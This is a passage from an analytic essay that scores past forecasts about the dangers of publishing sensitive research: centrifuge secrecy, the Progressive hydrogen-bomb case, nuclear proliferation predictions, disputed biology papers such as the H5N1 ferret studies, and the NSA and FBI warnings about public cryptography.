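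Officials responded by trying to classify the technology, although the most advanced work outside the Soviet Union was going on openly in West Germany. The United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands reached a "gentlemen's agreement" on secrecy in 1960–61 (Burr 2015, *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*). Few officials expected much from it. British experts pointed out that the research already in print was enough to build inefficient machines. John McCone, the commission's chairman, said that controlling the secret might be almost impossible but was "worth trying". News of the negotiations leaked, and front-page coverage made the centrifuge better known. Time's article *Atoms at Retail*, published that autumn, went much further than the classified studies, suggesting that "Mao, Castro, Nasser or whoever" might soon have a bomb and that no expert believed regulation could contain the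 knowledge.

The agreement held for about fifteen years. In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge designs from a plant in the Netherlands. The designs were not enough, so Khan and his associates also secretly bought equipment from foreign suppliers. Pakistan is generally thought to have had weapons-grade uranium by the mid-1980s, which roughly matches Union Carbide's forecast of nine years for a non-industrial country with outside help. Khan's network went on to supply Iran, North Korea and Libya. Iran took much longer than the forecast. According to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, Iran was still building its plants when outsiders exposed its programme in 2002, after more than 15 years of secret work.

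Many countries built centrifuges without leaked secrets like those Khan stole. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) reviewed the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and concluded that nearly all states could now build a basic machine without foreign help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that Kemp counted 14 countries that succeeded with minimal resources. In the commentary *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, says that 13 of the 20 had no outside help. The small difference doesn't affect the argument. At Union Carbide, a team of no more than 15 people had a working set of linked centrifuges within 15 months, though they had a proven design to copy and American industry behind them.

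Most of the countries that developed centrifuges themselves, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. Kemp told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that they seem content to be able to build one if they ever need to. The centrifuges that caused the most alarm were those of Pakistan and Khan's customers. So independent work spread the capability most widely, but theft and illicit sales did most of the damage. Open publication before 1960 contributed to both, though nobody has measured how much. Kemp's findings suggest that Pakistan might eventually have succeeded on its own. Other specialists think its industry was too weak, in which case the theft mattered a great deal.

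The classified warning of 1960 was therefore right about what countries could do. The popular version claimed too much, since Cuba and Egypt never built a bomb and China's 1964 test used uranium from a different process. Those who dismissed secrecy as futile were also partly wrong. Only a few countries had industrial-scale centrifuge plants until the mid-1970s, although some of that delay was due to a lack of interest. Kemp, a critic of technology controls, accepts that they still slow the spread of high-performance machines and hinder badly organised programmes such as Libya's.

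### The Progressive's hydrogen bomb article

In March 1979 the US Department of Energy asked a federal court to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and said he had worked from public sources. Three cabinet secretaries gave sworn statements about the secret's importance, and the government argued that publication would cause immediate and irreparable harm by helping other countries build hydrogen bombs.

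Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a construction manual and that only a country with substantial industry could use it, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country to move faster. He ordered the magazine not to publish, reasoning that wrongly silencing it would seriously injure free speech, but wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war, which no later ruling could put right. This reasoning didn't require the harm to be likely, so the absence of a catastrophe can't show that he was wrong. The government's claim was firmer and is easier to check against what happened.

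Its most eminent supporter was Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the wartime bomb. Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at the Livermore laboratory in California, thought Bethe had not seen all the evidence and proposed a debate by letter. Morland (2002) published all ten letters in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* after the government declassified three of them.

Bethe named the countries he was worried about, which few people in these disputes do. They were South Africa and Argentina, and to a lesser extent India and Brazil. He thought their scientists might not be good enough to find the main idea alone, and that seeing a route to the hydrogen bomb might tempt them to start on atomic bombs. His evidence was France, whose very able physicists had needed about ten years to get from one to the other. (The true figure was eight and a half, because Bethe dated the first French test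 too early.)

Kidder replied that there was no secret left to protect, because articles in scientific magazines had already disclosed the principle and any country able to build an atomic bomb could assemble a team to find and combine those articles. In 1977 a classification officer at Kidder's own laboratory had reported that German scientists understood the idea and that Japanese and Canadian scientists probably did too. Kidder argued that the real obstacles were getting the nuclear material and running a long series of tests, which would bring sanctions or even military action. He added that the lawsuit had done more harm than the article could, because the government had confirmed to the world that a man with only an undergraduate degree in economics had worked out the secret.

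Bethe conceded some points. He called one of the earlier disclosures "a slow leak rather than a blow-out", and said he wanted to keep secrecy as a first line of defence for as long as feasible. In his last note he told Kidder "you are right" about two of the published items, but still disagreed about France.

The government dropped the case in September 1979, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the magazine published the article that November. Of the four countries Bethe mentioned, Argentina and Brazil never built nuclear weapons. South Africa built six atomic bombs but no hydrogen bomb, and later dismantled them. India tested what it called a hydrogen bomb in 1998, though many outside experts doubt that it worked fully. North Korea, which Bethe did not mention, claimed to have tested one in 2016 and carried out a much larger test in 2017. No public evidence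 connects the Indian or North Korean programme to Morland's article.

The timing supports Kidder's view. North Korea took about 11 years to go from its first atomic test to its large test of 2017, and India took 24 years to go from its first test to its tests of 1998. The article was in print for all of North Korea's 11 years and 19 of India's, yet France had been faster without it. The comparison is rough, because North Korea is poorer than France was and India held back from testing for political reasons, but it suggests that learning the principle was not the main obstacle. Judging by the 47 years since, the government's forecast of immediate and irreparable harm was overstated. The article could still have saved some weapons programme a few months without the public learning of it, since the people who would know have no reason to say so.

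### How many countries would have the bomb

Many arguments for nuclear secrecy relied on the expectation that countries able to build the bomb would do so. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet "resisted the temptation" once it had the ability. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) reviewed six decades of proliferation forecasts from US intelligence documents and English-language scholarship. The table compares some of the best-known forecasts with what happened.

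| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| John F. Kennedy, as candidate, 1960 | 10 to 20 countries with a nuclear capability by the end of 1964 | 5 had tested a bomb |
| Robert McNamara, defence secretary, 1963 | At least 8 new nuclear powers within a decade | 2 (China and, undeclared, Israel) |
| Kennedy, as president, 1963 | 15 to 25 in the 1970s | 6 to 8, depending on how one counts India and South Africa |
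| Leonard Beaton, British analyst, 1966 | 32 by 1995 | 8, including undeclared arsenals |
| CIA, 1975 | 10 more countries with the potential and incentives | 2 (Pakistan and South Africa) |

Kennedy's figure of 15 to 25 is the most famous. Yusuf takes it to mean new nuclear states, though Kennedy's words better fit the total number, and it was far too high on either reading. Kennedy presented it only as a possibility, so strictly it can't be wrong. His forecast in a 1960 election debate was firmer and had a deadline. He attributed it to "new inventions" and probably had the centrifuge in mind, since the *New York Times* had put it on the front page two days earlier. The "capability" he forecast is vague, but if it meant having weapons, his figure was at least double the true number.

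Forecasters also underestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, mostly in particular countries. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, US intelligence still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. It also misjudged China's progress, and almost nobody expected India's tests in 1998. In 1962 Beaton and a colleague, John Maddox, predicted that India, Israel, Sweden and Canada would continue to refrain from building nuclear weapons. Sweden and Canada did refrain, but India and Israel went on to build them. After China's test, Beaton changed his view and made the most pessimistic forecast of the Cold War. Yusuf found that independent experts were usually more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies.

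Yusuf argues that the early forecasts overclaimed mainly because analysts counted the countries able to build a bomb and paid too little attention to whether they wanted one. McNamara's memorandum allows a small test of this, because he rated motives as well as ability. Among countries without the bomb, he rated China's motivation as high and that of Israel and Egypt as moderate to high. Counting only those three would have led to a forecast of three new nuclear states by 1973, and there were two. Kennedy left the ratings out of his public statement a month later. Motives were still an imperfect guide, because McNamara rated those of India and South Africa as low or unclear, and both eventually built weapons.

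The experts in Lugar's 2005 survey repeated the overclaim, but specialists may still know something useful about nuclear spread. The best evidence for this comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues. In 1988 and 1997, the researchers asked forecasters how likely each of about 20 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one test to prove it, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The first round had 13 forecasters, 4 of them specialists in nuclear matters, and the second had 34, 11 of them specialists. The last forecast period ended in 2022. By then three countries had done so, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006.

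Specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and generalists 0.057 (lower is better). Forecasting the overall rate of such events every time would have scored about 0.078. Both groups overestimated the risk on average, but specialists did so less. When specialists put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time (15 of 66 forecasts), against 45% for generalists (37 of 83). Specialists also missed fewer of the countries that did go nuclear, so their advantage did not come from forecasting high risk more often. On a parallel set of questions about secession and changing borders, specialists did no better than generalists.

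The study is small, and Tetlock and colleagues are frank about its faults. They identified specialists by asking people about their own careers, allowed about a minute per country, and chose slow-moving questions to give forecasters a fair chance. The hundreds of forecasts also all depend on the same three countries, so a specialist who had simply followed Pakistan and North Korea closely would have earned credit repeatedly, though specialists ought to have that kind of knowledge. Asking about each country separately may also have helped. To give a probability for Sweden, a forecaster must think about what its government wants, whereas a general sense of alarm is enough to guess how many countries will have the bomb.

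### Whether the warnings prevented what they predicted

Kennedy's defenders could argue that the warnings helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. McNamara wrote his memorandum to compare the spread of weapons with and without a ban on nuclear tests. Five months after Kennedy's statement, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial test ban. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970. If the forecasts helped bring about those treaties, they should not count as false alarms. Yusuf finds that the forecasts had a lasting influence on US policy, but that in some periods policy was at odds with them.

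The defence that some forecast harms were prevented is strongest for the CIA's 1975 list of ten countries. Taiwan and South Korea, both on the list, gave up weapons work under American pressure. Libya, also listed, abandoned its programme in 2003 after years of sanctions. If those three count as prevented harms, the CIA was right about five of the ten countries instead of two.

This argument is weaker for the forecasts of the early 1960s. In 1960, before any of these treaties existed, US intelligence listed Italy, Norway, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and Belgium as capable of building a bomb and judged that none of them was interested. Switzerland and Australia later seriously considered building one. But Canada, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands had no weapons programmes for a treaty to stop, and NATO had given them American protection for more than a decade before Kennedy's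 warning.

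## Published biology experiments: forecasts and outcomes

We know less about what followed the disputed biology papers because a biological weapons programme, unlike a nuclear one, doesn't need a visible test, and an attacker who learned something useful from a journal has no reason to admit it. We would probably find out about an attack that made many people ill, but we might not find out about a secret government programme.

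*Why has not there been more research of concern?* (Rappert, 2014) showed that disputes over such papers are rare. After the journals of the American Society for Microbiology adopted security guidelines in 2003, their editors sent 3 of a sample of 16,000 manuscripts for extra security review. Nature Publishing Group flagged 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, and rejected none on security grounds. Rappert thinks the numbers are low partly because of how reviewers define and weigh the danger, so they don't show that the other papers were harmless. The same few experiments recur in the debate. Critics singled them out as the most worrying, so they are a reasonable place to look for harm.

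### Mousepox and poliovirus

In early 2001, Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive for wild mice reported that they had accidentally made mousepox far more lethal. The altered virus killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and critics warned that someone could use the same idea to make smallpox resist its vaccine.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes the debate that followed. The Australian government had judged publication safer than withholding the result, largely because another group might otherwise make the same change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Some specialists thought the information could only do harm. Another group at the same institution said that the result was predictable. If so, a skilled attacker would have learned less from the published experiment than critics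 feared, but it was also harder to excuse the researchers for not foreseeing the result.

There is no public evidence that anyone has made vaccine-resistant smallpox. We can infer little about the paper from this, because only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold smallpox virus. Some experts credit the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs, the first of which US regulators approved in 2018. But the anthrax letters of autumn 2001 brought a lot of money into the field, and much of that work would probably have happened without the paper.

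In 2002 a team led by Eckard Wimmer at Stony Brook University in New York reported in *Science* that it had made infectious poliovirus from the virus's published genetic sequence, without a natural sample. Dave Weldon and other members of Congress proposed a resolution criticising the journal for printing a blueprint that terrorists could conceivably use to make human pathogens cheaply. Wimmer replied that specialists already knew it could be done and that the public should know too.

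No known attack followed, and polio would be a poor weapon where most people are vaccinated. Suk, Zmorzynska and colleagues (2011) argued in *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* that terrorists would be more likely to choose simpler methods. Weldon was more accurate about capability. Gronvall (2017), in *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons*, describes the technology for making viruses from scratch as inexpensive and available worldwide. The polio paper probably contributed little to this, since medical research was already driving down the price of manufactured DNA.

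Precautions make the accuracy of these forecasts harder to judge. Several companies that make DNA to order agreed to screen their customers and the sequences they order. If screening has turned attackers away, that is partly because of the early warnings. Gronvall found no public data on how much misuse screening stops.

### The milk supply and the 1918 virus

Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University used a mathematical model to study what would happen if someone put botulinum toxin into the US milk supply. Their paper described a weakness, as a report on a software flaw does, and estimated the benefit of better testing and processing. In May 2005, just before the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* was due to publish it, a senior US health official asked the journal not to, calling the paper "a road map for terrorists".

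The journal held the paper for about a month and then published it in full. Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, argued that the important facts were already easy to find and that the analysis would help defenders. The delay achieved little, because Wein had described the scenario in the *New York Times* while the journal was still deciding. No such attack is known to have occurred in the 21 years since. The benefit is also hard to establish, because nobody has shown how much the model contributed to any later improvement in milk safety.

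In October 2005 two teams published the last part of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus and an account of how they had rebuilt the virus. That strain had killed at least 50 million people. Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy called publication of the genome "extremely foolish" and compared it to publishing the design of a weapon of mass destruction. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a new panel advising the US government, disagreed. Its members unanimously recommended full publication, according to Tu, in *Between Publishing and Perishing?*

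Nobody is known to have used the genome as a weapon. The research also gives some reason to think the danger was smaller than Kurzweil and Joy supposed. After the 2009 influenza pandemic, scientists found that the vaccine for the new strain protected mice against the 1918 virus, which suggests that many people now have partial immunity. The experiment required the rebuilt virus, so the finding counts as a benefit of rebuilding it. The finding is weaker evidence for publishing the genome to everyone, since a few approved laboratories could have run the same test.

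### H5N1 in ferrets

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. That September, Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference that his team had produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had reached a similar result by a different method. The US government had funded both projects.

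The NSABB reviewed the two papers that autumn. It thought the main finding was important, because scientists had not known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals. But it feared that the details would let others make such a virus. In December, it recommended for the first time that journals leave out such details and publish only the conclusions. The plan was to give the full papers to people with a legitimate need for them, but no system existed to do this.

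Critics doubted that redaction could work. Tu reports that many scientists outside the two laboratories already knew the methods and results. Richard Ebright of Rutgers University, who wanted all such research stopped, called controls at the publication stage "utterly futile". In February 2012 a group convened by the World Health Organization, made up mostly of virologists, urged full publication.

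The board met again on 29–30 March to consider revised papers, new data and a classified briefing. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 for Fouchier's, subject to scientific clarifications. One member complained that the government had chosen speakers who favoured publication. Fouchier also needed a Dutch export licence, which he at first refused to apply for but later obtained. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

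NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) is unusually useful for scoring forecasts because it records both the majority's and the minority's reasons. The majority thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's mutations did, and that his paper would enable misuse in the near term.

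No known misuse has occurred in the 14 years since. This fits the majority's forecast better, but it doesn't refute the minority's claim about what the paper would make possible, because a paper can make an attack easier without anyone attempting one. Testing that claim directly would require building the virus, which no responsible scientist would do.

The forecasts of benefit are easier to check. The majority thought the mutations might help officials recognise dangerous strains in birds and mammals, judge the risk they posed and choose strains for vaccines. NIH (2012), the federal agency that funded the research, went further and told the journals that the information had "clear value" for preparing for a pandemic. The minority replied that viruses in nature might evolve differently, and that focusing on these mutations could distract from more important ones. They added that existing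 surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it had spread.

Supporters of the research cite some practical uses. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) drew partly on these experiments to compile a list of genetic changes for laboratories to look for in H5N1 samples. In 2013 scientists recognised some of the changes in viruses from patients in Cambodia, and supporters say this influenced the choice of a strain for a possible vaccine. The majority had predicted roughly these benefits, though they have been small in scale.

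Genetic evidence suggests that H5N1 entered American dairy cattle in late 2023, but laboratories didn't identify it until 25 March 2024, after vets in Texas had noticed that cows were ill and giving less milk. A list of mutations could not help while nobody was testing cows for influenza. The virus also spread largely through milk and milking equipment, rather than through the air as in the ferret experiments. By spring 2025 US authorities had confirmed 70 human infections, most of them mild, and one death. They had found no spread from person to person.

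Once samples arrived, scientists searched them for mutations linked to adaptation in mammals. They found one in the virus from the first infected Texas farm worker, but researchers had known about that mutation since well before 2011. The ferret papers therefore helped scientists interpret H5N1 samples but did not lead to earlier detection. On this evidence, the minority's forecast about surveillance was better. NIH claimed too much, and the majority said only that the information "may" help, which is too weak a claim for any outcome to disprove.

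Much the same benefit might have come from publishing redacted papers and giving flu laboratories private access to the full versions. Fouchier's supporters can fairly reply that nobody had built a system for such access, and that laboratories in the countries with the most H5N1 might have been the last to receive it. The majority also feared that redaction would damage international cooperation, but that forecast remains untested because the journals never redacted the papers.

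### The withheld botulinum sequence

In 2013 researchers in California reported a new type of botulinum toxin from a sick infant and said existing antitoxins didn't neutralise it. If so, doctors would have had no specific treatment after an attack. The researchers asked their journal to publish the work without the toxin's genetic sequence, and the editors agreed because no antitoxin was available.

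The alarm was largely mistaken. When other laboratories received the bacterium, they found that existing antitoxins worked. Pellett, Tepp and colleagues (2016), in *Purification and Characterization of Botulinum Neurotoxin FA*, confirmed this with purified toxin and found it less potent in mice than a common type already known. However, a later review, *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, reports that existing antitoxins neutralise the toxin 20 to more than 500 times less efficiently than they neutralise the standard types, depending on the antitoxin. The original researchers had noticed a real difference, but the claim that the toxin resisted treatment was wrong.

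Lewis and colleagues argue that withholding the sequence limited how many groups could work on treatments and made the risk harder to assess. Withholding it also made it harder to discover that the reason for doing so was wrong. A count of attacks would miss harms from restriction like this one. The harm was probably small, though. Other laboratories corrected the error after receiving samples, without needing the sequence to be published first, and nobody has identified a patient who suffered because of the delay.

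### Horsepox

Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that may no longer exist in nature. David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta made the virus from manufactured DNA, with support from a company that hoped to turn it into a safer smallpox vaccine. The work became widely known in 2017, and *PLOS ONE* published the paper in January 2018 after the journal's reviewers judged the benefits to outweigh the risks.

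Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity specialist at George Mason University, warned that the work made it easier to recreate smallpox. He also doubted the promised benefit, since a safer vaccine already existed and he expected little demand for another. Evans's main reassurance was that the poliovirus experiment had already shown what was possible and that the world would have to accept it.

Nobody is known to have recreated smallpox since then. Eight years is a short time, and far fewer people have the necessary skills than can read the paper, so the warning about smallpox remains unresolved. Koblentz's forecast about the vaccine has been accurate so far. US regulators licensed the existing safer vaccine in 2019, and health services relied on it during the mpox outbreak of 2022. The horsepox vaccine was still unlicensed in 2025.

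### Forecasts with deadlines

People who objected to these papers seldom gave a date or a probability, so we have to rely on general forecasts of biological attack, such as those Lugar collected in 2005. In January of that year, Bill Frist, then US Senate majority leader, predicted an "inevitable" attack within the next ten years.

A commission set up by Congress and chaired by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent made the best-known forecast in December 2008. It wrote that "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency", a weapon of mass destruction, meaning a nuclear or biological weapon, would "more likely than not" be used in a terrorist attack somewhere by the end of 2013. It thought a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* quotes the opening condition in full, but many news reports left it out.

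The forecast's condition doesn't excuse its failure, because by the commission's own account decisive action had not been taken. In January 2010 the commission gave the US government an F for its preparations to respond to a biological attack. It also repeated its warning, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Biological Threats* (2010) criticised as exaggerated.

The wording makes the prediction harder to score. Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* reports that commission member Henry Sokolski objected to the prediction, pointing out that the government estimate behind it would count even a "single letter bomb that might kill one or several people". In April 2013 a man in Mississippi posted letters containing ricin, a poison from castor beans, to President Obama, a senator and a judge. Nobody fell ill. The treaty banning biological weapons covers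 toxins such as ricin, so a generous scorer could say that the commission was right. Most readers of its report would have expected something much worse, and on that reading it was wrong. Whether Frist's forecast was right also depends on which reading is used.

In 2015 Crystal Boddie and three colleagues published *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, a survey of 59 American specialists in biology and security. They explain that deciding whether to restrict research requires estimating how likely an attack is and how vulnerable legitimate research is to misuse. They asked each question twice and showed the experts the group's anonymous answers in between, so they could reconsider without deferring to a famous colleague. The mean estimate of the probability of a large-scale biological attack within ten years was 57.5%, and individual answers ranged from 1% to 100%.

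No such attack is known to have happened by the end of 2025. The table gives scores that exclude the ricin letters.

| Forecast | Period | Stated chance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar's experts, major biological attack (mean) | 2005–15 | 32.6% | 0.11 |
| Frist, biological attack | 2005–15 | "Inevitable", read as 100% | 1.00 |
| Graham–Talent commission, biological or nuclear attack | 2008–13 | Over 50% | Over 0.25 |
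| Boddie survey, large-scale biological attack (mean) | 2015–25 | 57.5% | 0.33 |

Boddie's experts did worse than someone who answered 50% to everything, but a single event that didn't happen is weak evidence. They gave a 42.5% probability to the decade passing without the event, and a forecaster who put the event at 5% would have given that outcome 95%. The outcome therefore favours the 5% forecast by only about 2.2 to one.

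Lugar's and Boddie's periods run almost end to end, so combining them gives a slightly stronger test. Together the two groups gave twenty quiet years a probability of 0.674 × 0.425 ≈ 0.29. A forecast of 5% for each decade would have given 0.95² ≈ 0.90, so the outcome favors that forecast by about three to one. I would not add the commission's forecast because its five years fall inside Lugar's ten.

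The disagreement among Boddie's experts may be more informative than their average. Their answers ranged from 1% to 100% even after they had seen one another's views, so they can't all have been drawing competently on the same evidence. They agreed much more about research policy. Boddie (2015) reported in *Assessing the Biological Threat*, a presentation of the results, that 51 of the 59 thought there should be a "red line" for research on biological threats, but few said where it should be. The survey therefore doesn't show which of the disputed papers they would have stopped, or how much they thought stopping them would reduce the chance of an attack.

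High estimates also had a financial cost. Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, noted that the US budget for 2006 gave NIH $1.76 billion for biodefence research and $120 million for influenza. He argued that natural disease was the far greater danger and that producing plague or smallpox as an aerosol was well beyond the ability of any known terrorist group. An influenza pandemic began in 2009, and no terrorist group is known to have produced either weapon. His assessment has so far been more accurate than the warnings he was answering, though some biodefence spending was also useful against natural outbreaks.

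### Warnings that reached al-Qaeda

Public warnings can give attackers useful information. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote in a memorandum that his group became aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them", and that the enemy had repeatedly expressed concern about how easy they were to make. Leitenberg links the remark to a television appearance in November 1997, when William Cohen, the US defence secretary, held up a bag of sugar while claiming that a similarly small amount of anthrax could devastate Washington. Leitenberg considers the claim greatly exaggerated.

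This evidence is valuable because attackers seldom explain where they got an idea, but it is only one sentence in one document. Al-Zawahiri was trying to interest colleagues in a project, and the link to Cohen is Leitenberg's inference. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 after trying and failing to make biological weapons, and newspapers around the world had covered the story. Al-Qaeda's leaders would probably have become interested at some point without Cohen's warnings, which may have brought that forward by a year or two.

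Al-Qaeda's anthrax project failed. The group recruited a Pakistani microbiologist to find materials and a Malaysian with a biology degree to do the laboratory work, but they apparently never obtained a dangerous strain. In December 2001 investigators found 11 books and 21 journal papers at a training camp near Kandahar. Nearly all the papers dated from the 1950s and 1960s. Al-Qaeda's use of published science supports part of the case for restriction, but limiting new papers in 2001 would not have removed this decades-old material from libraries.

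The memorandum suggests that the harmful part of the warnings was the claim that biological weapons were easy to make. Someone who warns privately, or who admits that such weapons are hard to make, gives an attacker less encouragement. Similarly, Lewis and colleagues argue that a late attempt to suppress a paper's result advertises it and shows attackers which approaches experts fear most. The US government's lawsuit against *The Progressive* had the same effect.

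### Accidents and misuse

Many opponents of the ferret experiments feared an accident as much as an attack. Forecasters often combine the two, as Rees did in his bet on "bioterror or bioerror", but they have different causes. An accident can happen whenever someone does the experiment, whether or not anyone publishes it. Removing the methods from Fouchier's paper would not have made his laboratory safer, but it could have reduced the risk of an accident elsewhere if fewer laboratories had then repeated the work.

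Accidents have a much worse record than misuse of published research. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* lists several, none of which came from an outsider following a published paper. In 1977 an influenza strain from the 1950s reappeared, probably through a Soviet vaccine trial or a laboratory escape, and caused an epidemic. In 1978 Janet Parker, who worked above a British laboratory that was studying smallpox, became the last person to die of the disease. In 2003 and 2004 six people caught SARS in incidents at three laboratories. In 2015 the United States discovered that it had mistakenly sent out live anthrax instead of dead samples in 575 shipments over a decade.

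Forecasts of accidents with altered influenza differ enormously. Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, who opposed the ferret experiments, estimated in 2014 that each laboratory doing such work had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year. Fouchier used the same simple model and got a figure more than ten million times lower, as Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) note in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*. Events since then can't show which estimate is most accurate, because even the highest would imply only about a 10% chance of a pandemic if ten laboratories had done this work for ten years.

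The anthrax letters of 2001 are the deadliest known case of deliberate misuse connected to modern research. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had access to anthrax and had spent decades studying it in US government laboratories. Tu asks whether restricting access to the latest anthrax research would have kept it from him, and notes that an expert attacker might be able to claim a legitimate need to see restricted papers.

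### What secret programmes could hide

The absence of known misuse is fairly strong evidence that terrorists have not used this research in a large attack, but weak evidence that governments have not used it. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. When anthrax escaped from a plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed dozens of people, officials blamed contaminated meat, and the real cause took more than a decade to emerge. Iraq began its programme in 1974, and UN inspectors confirmed it only in 1995. If a government had started using the mousepox paper for weapons work in 2001, outsiders might still not know.

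Intelligence agencies haven't resolved this uncertainty. Leitenberg found that official US estimates of the number of countries with offensive programmes peaked at about 13 in mid-2001, then fell by between a quarter and a third as analysts reconsidered what they knew. But in 2017 Gronvall thought it highly likely that some treaty members had such programmes. Even a defector who described a programme might not know which papers its scientists had found useful, and those scientists could have made the same discoveries themselves.

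## Public cryptography: forecasts and outcomes

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, often by courier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way to avoid this. In a public-key system, each person has two linked keys, one to publish and one to keep private. Anyone can lock a message with the published key, but only the private key opens it. The owner can also sign a document with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the published one. In 1977 three MIT researchers devised RSA, the best-known public-key system. It relies on the fact that computers can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, while no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from a large enough product in a reasonable time. Nobody had proved, however, that a faster method of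 attack was impossible. Public-key systems let strangers communicate securely without meeting, which online banking and shopping depend on.

### The NSA's warnings

The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Corrigan-Gibbs reports in *Keeping Secrets* that its officials regarded the Stanford technique as classified, although Diffie and Hellman had worked without secret material. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing from a home address, warned the engineering society that published such papers that it might be breaking arms-export law. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, but told Hellman that the university couldn't pay a fine or go to jail for anyone. Hellman presented two students' papers for them that October, and the government took no action.

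The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, made the forecast publicly in a 1979 speech, published as *The NSA Perspective on Telecommunications Protection in the Nongovernmental Sector*. He saw a "very real and critical danger" that unrestrained public discussion of cryptology would seriously damage the government's ability to gather intelligence. The NSA wanted a law to restrict research, but Congress was unwilling to pass one. The agency settled for a voluntary review, in which authors sent it their papers when they submitted them to journals.

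Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, counted about 46 papers that had gone through this review. The NSA objected to two and settled both cases with the authors. George Davida, whose own encryption device had briefly been under a government secrecy order, was the only member of the group that designed the review to vote against it. Davida feared it would become compulsory, but it never did. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through, but the two biggest breakthroughs were already in print. The review lasted about a decade before it "fell apart", in Inman's words, as uses for cryptography multiplied.

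Inman later judged the original warning too strong. Foreign governments and companies adopted the new methods much more slowly than the NSA had expected, so it lost less intelligence than it had feared. Inman is not a neutral judge, but his view is consistent with a leaked NSA strategy document from 2012, which described a "golden age" of signals intelligence. Other leaked documents showed that the agency spent about $250 million a year on a programme that included weakening commercial encryption. So encryption was an obstacle, but the agency could often get around it.

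Blocking the Stanford and MIT papers would probably have delayed public cryptography by only a few years. British government mathematicians had secretly found the main ideas between 1970 and 1974, and Ralph Merkle, one of the students Hellman spoke for, had independently reached a similar idea while studying at Berkeley.

Hellman also forecast that poor commercial cryptography would become an economic and privacy threat as business moved onto computers. Inman now agrees, and told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he were in the same position again, his priority would be getting good encryption to companies quickly. The NSA had pressed IBM to shorten the key of the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for banks and other businesses, from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so removing eight made a search 2⁸ = 256 times easier. Diffie and Hellman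 warned in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in less than three days. Diffie and Hellman were right about the weakness, though nobody has shown that thieves ever built such a machine.

### The FBI's warnings in the 1990s

By the 1990s the argument had moved from research papers to products. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the free encryption program PGP in 1991. Federal investigators spent three years looking into whether this counted as exporting a munition, then dropped the case. In April 1993 the White House announced what ACM (1994) calls the Escrowed Encryption Initiative. It promoted the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government kept copies of the keys, but few people bought the chip.

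FBI director Louis Freeh told the Senate in 1997 that widespread unbreakable encryption would ultimately "devastate" the ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism. That year Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist and the best-known academic defender of Clipper, and William Baugh, a former FBI official, looked for evidence of such harm. They estimated that at least 500 criminal cases worldwide had involved encryption, and that the number was growing by 50% to 100% a year. In most of the cases they studied, investigators had obtained the key, broken the encryption or found enough other evidence. Denning later backed away from supporting restrictions.

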